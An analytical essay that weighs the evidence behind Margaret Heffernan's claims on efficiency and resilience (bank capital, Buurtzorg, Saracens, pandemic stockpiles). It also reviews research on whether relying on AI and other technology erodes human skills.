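Economists have come closest to putting a price on reserves in banking. A bank's capital is the funding that comes from its shareholders, who take losses first. If a bank lends £100, with £3 from shareholders and £97 from depositors and other lenders, it becomes insolvent once it loses more than £3. With £10 from shareholders, it can absorb losses of up to £10. After the 2008 crisis, international regulators raised the requirement for the best-quality capital from 2 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets to 7 percent, including a buffer, and set higher levels for the largest banks.

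The Basel Committee, which sets these standards, estimated in 2010 that each extra percentage point of capital would reduce a country's output by 0.09 percent, mainly by making loans more expensive. It put the total cost of a typical banking crisis at 63 percent of a year's output. An extra point of capital therefore pays for itself if it cuts the yearly chance of a crisis by 0.14 percentage points, or one crisis every 700 years. Countries had been having a crisis every 20 to 25 years, so the case for more capital was strong.

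Heffernan may concede too much when she calls the extra capital inefficient. Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig, in *The Bankers' New Clothes* (2013), explain that a bank can lend its shareholders' money just as it lends its depositors', and doesn't have to lock it in a vault. Banks prefer to borrow partly because they get tax relief on interest and expect governments to rescue them. Taxpayers gain much of what banks lose by holding more capital.

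Capital doesn't protect banks from every surprise, though. Credit Suisse ended 2022 with a capital ratio of about 14 percent, twice the basic requirement. Its customers withdrew their money anyway, and the Swiss authorities arranged its sale to UBS in March 2023.

### Buurtzorg's figures

Heffernan says in the talk that patients of Buurtzorg, the Dutch nursing organisation founded by Jos de Blok, "got better in half the time" and that costs fell by 30 percent. In the 2020 article she attributes the recovery figure to an audit by the accountants EY and says the 30 percent saving appeared when the experiment expanded. In 2025 she put the saving at 33 percent and said it was because patients recovered faster.

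The audit dates from 2009, when the firm was called Ernst & Young. In Frederic Laloux's account of it in *Reinventing Organizations* (2014), Buurtzorg's clients needed close to 40 percent fewer hours of care than other organisations' clients and stayed in care half as long. Time in care doesn't measure recovery, so it doesn't support the much stronger claim that patients "got better in half the time". Many home-care patients have chronic illnesses or are dying, and people also leave home care because they have learned to look after themselves, their family has taken over or they have moved into a nursing home. Some of these are good outcomes, but they don't necessarily mean the patient recovered.

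The 30 percent saving is plausible for home care but does not hold for the total cost of looking after the patients. Buurtzorg's highly qualified nurses cost more per hour, but 40 percent fewer hours at an hourly cost one-sixth higher would cut the home care bill by 30 percent. A 2015 case study by Bradford Gray and colleagues for the Commonwealth Fund, an American health research foundation, describes a later analysis by the consultants KPMG that allowed for differences between patients. Buurtzorg's home care was still cheap, but once KPMG added the cost of doctors, hospitals and nursing homes, its patients cost about as much as the Dutch average.

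In the talk, Heffernan presents Buurtzorg as a victory of nurses' judgement over standardised work. She leaves out that de Blok automated the paperwork at the same time as he freed the nurses, which she explains in her 2020 article. Because the experiment changed both, nobody can say how much of the saving came from each.

There is less evidence from copies abroad. Vari Drennan and colleagues studied an early English team in south London in 2018, and Mirza Lalani and colleagues studied one in east London in 2019. Patients generally liked the service and nurses valued their independence, but the teams had trouble fitting into the health service's procedures. Neither study showed that patients recovered faster or that the teams saved money. Heffernan said de Blok failed with the fire service because it was too centralised, and the same may be true of parts of the NHS.

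### Saracens and Love Week

Heffernan's example of the rugby club Saracens has aged worst. She argues that all the leading teams now train the same way, so Saracens looked for an advantage elsewhere by taking its players on ski trips and to see social projects in Chicago. She says the players came back more loyal to one another and stayed calm under pressure on the pitch. Their opponents, she says, were in awe but "too in thrall to efficiency" to copy them.

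On 5 November 2019, less than four months after the talk, an independent panel fined Saracens £5.36 million and deducted 35 league points for breaking the salary cap in each of the previous three seasons. The club had failed to declare payments to players, some made through joint investments with its owner. It had overspent by just over £2 million in total, against a basic cap of about £7 million a year. In January 2020 the league announced that it would also relegate Saracens at the end of the season, because the club could not show that it was now within the cap.

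Heffernan could not have known about the ruling, but it badly weakens her inference. Saracens won two English titles and two European Cups in those three seasons, and she treats the trips as what set the club apart. But Saracens was also spending more on players than the rules allowed. The trips may still have helped, and the club won the English title again in 2023. But extra money can buy better players and keep them together long enough to become loyal, so we can't tell from the results what the trips contributed. Obeying the cap is also a better explanation than a love of efficiency for why rivals failed to keep up.

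There is even less evidence for the effect of "Love Week", a week of mutual praise at Verve, the London technology company. Heffernan says that it made the whole company more productive, but she gives no figure for productivity before or after, and no outside evaluation has surfaced. Verve should have been able to supply a figure, since she says its chief executive measured almost everything.

### The pandemic and the shortages

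Heffernan thought the pandemic confirmed her argument. She wrote in 2020 that the overuse of efficiency had left Britain's National Health Service unprepared, and told Aubrey that efficiently run health systems around the world had run short of equipment, staff and beds. The shortages were real, but to show that efficiency caused them she would need to compare countries with more and less spare capacity, which she does not do.

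Britain had prepared for a pandemic. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States and Britain the two best-prepared countries in the world, and both later had very high death tolls. Heather Hallett, who chairs Britain's public inquiry, concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans concentrated on influenza. That finding supports Heffernan's advice to keep several options open more than it supports her complaint about efficiency. It also shows how hard the advice is to follow, since officials thought they were preparing for pandemics in general but had prepared for only one kind.

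In her later advice, Heffernan recommends robustness in fewer places, and an operations manager could accept most of what she says. In Think:Act's *Embracing the unknown*, an interview from the pandemic, she reserves it for systems that are both complex and critical to the organisation. In the 2020 article she warns that treating everything as complex leads to bloated, overcautious projects. By 2025 she was calling "just in case" a counterbalance to "just in time".

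The best evidence on whether larger stocks helped comes from France. Raphaël Lafrogne-Joussier, Julien Martin and Isabelle Mejean, in *Supply Shocks in Supply Chains* (2022), compared French firms that bought supplies from China just before its lockdown in early 2020 with similar firms that bought elsewhere. Between February and April, sales at the firms that relied on China fell by about 5 percent relative to the others. Among the firms that relied on China, those with larger stocks coped better. Those that had spread their purchases over several countries did not, which counts against the idea that a firm can quickly replace a supplier that fails.

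The study covers only three months and does not compare the benefit of the stocks with the cost of holding them. Toyota, the company that made "just in time" famous, had already decided that some parts were worth that cost. Reuters reported in March 2021 that Toyota had its suppliers keep two to six months' worth of computer chips after the 2011 earthquake in Japan. Toyota kept its factories running in early 2021 while competitors shut theirs, but the reserve did not last, and it cut its planned production for September by 40 percent. Companies can also end up with too much stock. In June 2022 the American retailer Target, which had built up its stocks during the shortages, had to cancel orders and cut prices to clear goods that customers no longer wanted.

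## Does relying on technology erode human skills?

Heffernan says in the talk, "The more we let machines think for us ..." Researchers call this deskilling, which means that a person loses an ability, or never acquires it, because a machine does the task. The claim is about what people can do unaided, so it could be true even if people using machines do better work than people did before.

Heffernan treats three separate claims as one. Experts may lose a skill by not using it, beginners may never learn it because a machine did the exercises for them, and others may keep the skill but stop paying attention, like the doctors she describes with their digital records. These claims need different evidence and have different remedies. Experts who have lost a skill need practice, beginners may need less help, and distracted doctors may just need better software.

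### Heffernan's later views

Heffernan has since softened the claim. She told Aubrey that she had run technology companies for nine years and was not "anti-tech". She no longer knows most of her friends' phone numbers, because her phone stores them, and she doesn't mind. Before handing a task to a machine, she suggests, people should ask whether they would care if they never did it again. This position is more sensible than the talk's, because it allows that some skills aren't worth keeping. But if the future is as unpredictable as she says, people will often misjudge which skills they will need.

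Heffernan objects most to software that helps decide who gets parole, which children are at risk from their parents, and which teachers to hire or fire. She says nobody can find out how such a system made a mistake, so neither the officials nor the people they judge can learn from the mistake. This is mainly a complaint about accountability, and it would apply even if the officials' judgement did not decline.

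In her February 2025 article for Think:Act, Heffernan wrote that AI "shows promise" but that people must scrutinise and debate its proposals, because a good decision is one that leaders can explain. She also complained that young employees rarely think independently. She blamed schools that reward right answers and managers who reward hitting targets, and didn't mention machines as a cause. She observed that keen players of computer games are often better than senior executives at imagining different futures. If schools and managers discourage independent thought, its decline is weak evidence that technology erodes human skills.

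A month later, in an article on AI and artists, Heffernan (2025) argued that AI companies owe much of their value to work they have taken from writers, musicians and visual artists. She added that artists' jobs were disappearing, and gave the example of writing advertising jingles, a classic entry-level job in music. This suggests that beginners such as young composers can also miss out on a skill without ever using AI, because the jobs that would have taught them no longer exist.

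Heffernan's 2025 book *Embracing Uncertainty* presents artists as people who live well without knowing what comes next. According to New Books Network's *Margaret Heffernan, "Embracing Uncertainty"*, she argues that relying on the certainties that technology promises makes people more anxious and leaves no room for invention. She made a similar argument in her 2019 talk.

### Experts who stop practising

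The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from Polish endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen during the examination. The clinics used the AI only on some days, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided work in the three months before it was introduced with their unaided work in the three months after.

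The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found an adenoma in 22.4 percent of 648 patients. The drop was statistically significant, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference. But the doctors still found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before.

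AI may not have caused the drop. The days with AI were chosen at random, but the clinics that got it and the date they got it were not, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. The workload did change. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have spent less time looking for growths, which they do while withdrawing the camera, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long withdrawal took.

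The results from days with AI also raise doubts about whether AI alone was to blame. On those days the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, no better than without AI a few months earlier. A change in patients or workload would lower detection rates both with and without AI, although doctors who had come to rely on the software might also do worse while using it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), likewise warned against blaming AI alone.

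Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had 28 years of experience on average, so three months of occasional help probably didn't erase much of what they knew. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on AI made them less motivated and focused when it was off. That could still harm patients, but it would probably be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Stephen Casner and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. This fits quite well with Heffernan's remark about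 thinking, though the researchers had no earlier tests of the same pilots for comparison.

### Beginners who never learn

The evidence on beginners is stronger because it includes randomised experiments. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes one of the largest, conducted with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and the students practised on set problems, then took an exam on similar problems without help. The researchers assigned whole classes to practise with textbooks and notes, an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, or a tutor version. The tutor's prompt included the correct solutions and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer.

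Students who used textbooks scored 28 percent on the practice problems. Those who used the chatbot scored 14 percentage points higher, and those who used the tutor scored 36 points higher. On the exam, the textbook group scored 32 percent, the chatbot group scored about 5 points lower, and the tutor group scored about the same as the textbook group.

The chatbot got the practice problems right only about half the time, but Bastani and colleagues compared problems on which it made more and fewer errors and concluded that errors were not the main cause of the harm. Students mostly used the chatbot as a crutch, and their most common message was "What is the answer?" Those who had used it didn't think they had learned less, and those who had used the tutor thought, wrongly, that they had done better on the exam. The tutor avoided the harm, but even with its hints students learned no more than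 they would have from a textbook.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 competent programmers to learn Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. They ran the trial through a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster, and scored about 4 points lower on a 27-point quiz afterwards.

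The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. This result is the closest to Heffernan's concern, because programmers have to find errors when something unexpected goes wrong. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI, and so had more practice fixing them.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups:

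| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
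| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who asked the AI assistant only about concepts took about as long as those who worked without AI, who averaged 23 minutes. But the groups were tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions may already have been better at learning.

Very brief use of AI can also affect people's later work. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave online volunteers 15 fraction problems. One group had a chatbot for the first 12, then lost it without warning for the last three. They solved 57 percent of those three, compared with 73 percent for people who had worked alone throughout, and skipped nearly twice as many.

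Much of that gap came from a flaw in the experiment. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could pass by copying from the chatbot. They excluded 41 people from the control group and only six from the AI group. In a second experiment, they tested everyone before the chatbot appeared. The gap shrank to 71 percent against 77 percent, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The 61 percent of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers did worst, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as the control group.

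Ten minutes is too short a time to forget fractions. The volunteers had less practice than the control group, but some had probably also got used to easy answers and stopped trying, especially since their pay didn't depend on how well they did. As with the Polish doctors, it is hard to tell reduced ability from reduced effort.

A longer trial with chess students suggests that the effect on learning can last. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes how more than 200 students trained for three months with an AI tutor that chose when to give tips. Half could also ask for help at any time, including the best next move. These students rarely asked at first, but by the end they were requesting a move every three or four turns. They improved by 30 percent and the others by 64 percent, and a gap remained weeks later. The students who could ask for help still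 got better at chess, so the trial shows slower learning but no erosion of skill. Both groups had AI, so it can't show whether either learned more or less than students without any.

Other experiments have found that AI helps people learn. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) reports on 274 people who studied mathematics with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no help. Scores rose by 17 percent with ChatGPT's hints and by 1.85 percent with no help. This is compatible with the Turkish result, because the Turkish students who did worse could ask for answers whenever they wanted, and they were compared with students who had textbooks and notes. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* (2026), on mentoring for disadvantaged students, also concludes that AI can help students manage their own learning if its designers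 stop it from giving answers.

Heffernan's sentence is therefore too general when applied to beginners. Letting a machine solve a problem tends to reduce how much people learn, but using one to understand the problem often doesn't.

### Doctors and screens

Her example of doctors is partly a matter of time, since a doctor can't look at a screen and a patient at once. For a study published in 2014, Enid Montague and Onur Asan filmed 100 visits to doctors who used electronic records and found that the doctors spent about a third of each visit looking at the screen. That left them less time to read patients' faces, but it doesn't mean that they had become worse at it.

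More technology may help here. AI scribes listen to the conversation and draft the doctor's notes. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Paul Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to use one of two scribes or to work as usual for two months. One scribe cut the time spent on each note by 9.5 percent relative to the control group, while the other made no significant difference. Doctors used the scribes in only about 30 percent of visits, which may have limited the benefit.

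Doctors don't necessarily spend the time they save on notes with patients, and the trial did not measure where the doctors looked. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (Aaron Tierney and colleagues, 2025) gives some indirect evidence from a large Californian medical group. Nearly half of the patients surveyed said their doctor had spent less time than usual looking at the computer, but the survey had no control group.

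Scribes could also restore doctors' attention while weakening their skill at judging what mattered in a visit. Doctors who write their own notes have to make that judgment, while those who only approve a draft may get less practice at it. Lukac and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

The best available experiment is evidence against Heffernan's worry about software that steers people towards those they will like. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut by about a third the content that some 23,000 American users saw from like-minded sources for three months around the 2020 election. This had no measurable effect on how the users felt about the other political side. Three months may be too short to undo years of habit, and feelings about a party are only a rough guide to how well somebody gets on with its supporters.

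### Can machines invent?

Heffernan also says that technologies try to "force-fit a standardized model of a predictable reality" onto a surprising world, while people have a limitless capacity for invention. Her description of technology fits the supermarket's task allocator well, but by late 2026 it did not fit the most capable AI systems.

In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. The conjecture implies that, under a standard assumption, no fast method can even slightly improve on the usual approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, considers the proof's construction completely new, so the AI invented something by any ordinary standard.

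AI has been less inventive at other work. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

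One likely reason for the difference is that mathematicians can check a proof by hand or by computer, so an AI can try many strange ideas and discard those that fail. Nobody has a similar check for whether a research report has picked out what matters. Heffernan says that technology leaves out whatever people can't measure, and Epoch AI's results give that some support. That claim is much narrower than the claim that machines standardise and people invent, and better models may soon narrow it further.

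Heffernan's claim about deskilling concerns people, so inventions by machines do not refute it. Calculators are far better than people at arithmetic, but people who always use them may still get worse at it. Better machines could speed up the loss of skill by giving people more reason to delegate.

How much the loss of skills matters depends partly on what machines can do. Heffernan wants people to keep their skills because she expects machines to fail when something surprising happens. If machines could improvise as well as people, losing that ability might be no worse than forgetting a phone number. But people would still need enough skill to notice when a machine was wrong, and somebody would still have to answer for decisions about parole or children at risk.

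### What would settle the question

Few researchers have studied this question by following people for years. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 drivers and retested 13 of them three years later. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had a steeper decline in spatial memory. But 13 people is a very small sample, and the drivers had chosen how much to use GPS.

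Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that no one has shown that AI erodes the learning of skills across a whole population. Records of AI use show what people get done with it but provide little evidence of what they could do alone. Fan proposes linking those records to independent tests, with users' consent, and varying whether the AI supplies answers, hints, feedback or evaluation.

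To test Heffernan's claim, researchers would need to follow beginners and experts in several occupations for several years. They could randomly assign workplaces to AI that gives answers, AI that gives only hints, or no AI, and test everyone without AI every few months. Paying for correct answers would help to separate ability from effort. The tests should include unfamiliar problems as well as routine ones, because Heffernan is worried about surprises. They should also include some tasks that the AI never did, to show whether any loss of skill extends to those tasks. At the end, everyone would practise without AI for a few months and retake the tests, to show whether lost skills return.

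If the groups that had used AI quickly caught up once they practiced, the loss of skill would be real but minor. Heffernan would be right about a serious problem if the gap grew each year, remained after practice and appeared in tasks they had never used AI for.

The hardest part might be keeping one group from using AI. In an early pilot by Shen and Tamkin, 35 percent of the people asked to work without it used it anyway. In the next pilot, they gave explicit warnings, and about 25 percent still did.
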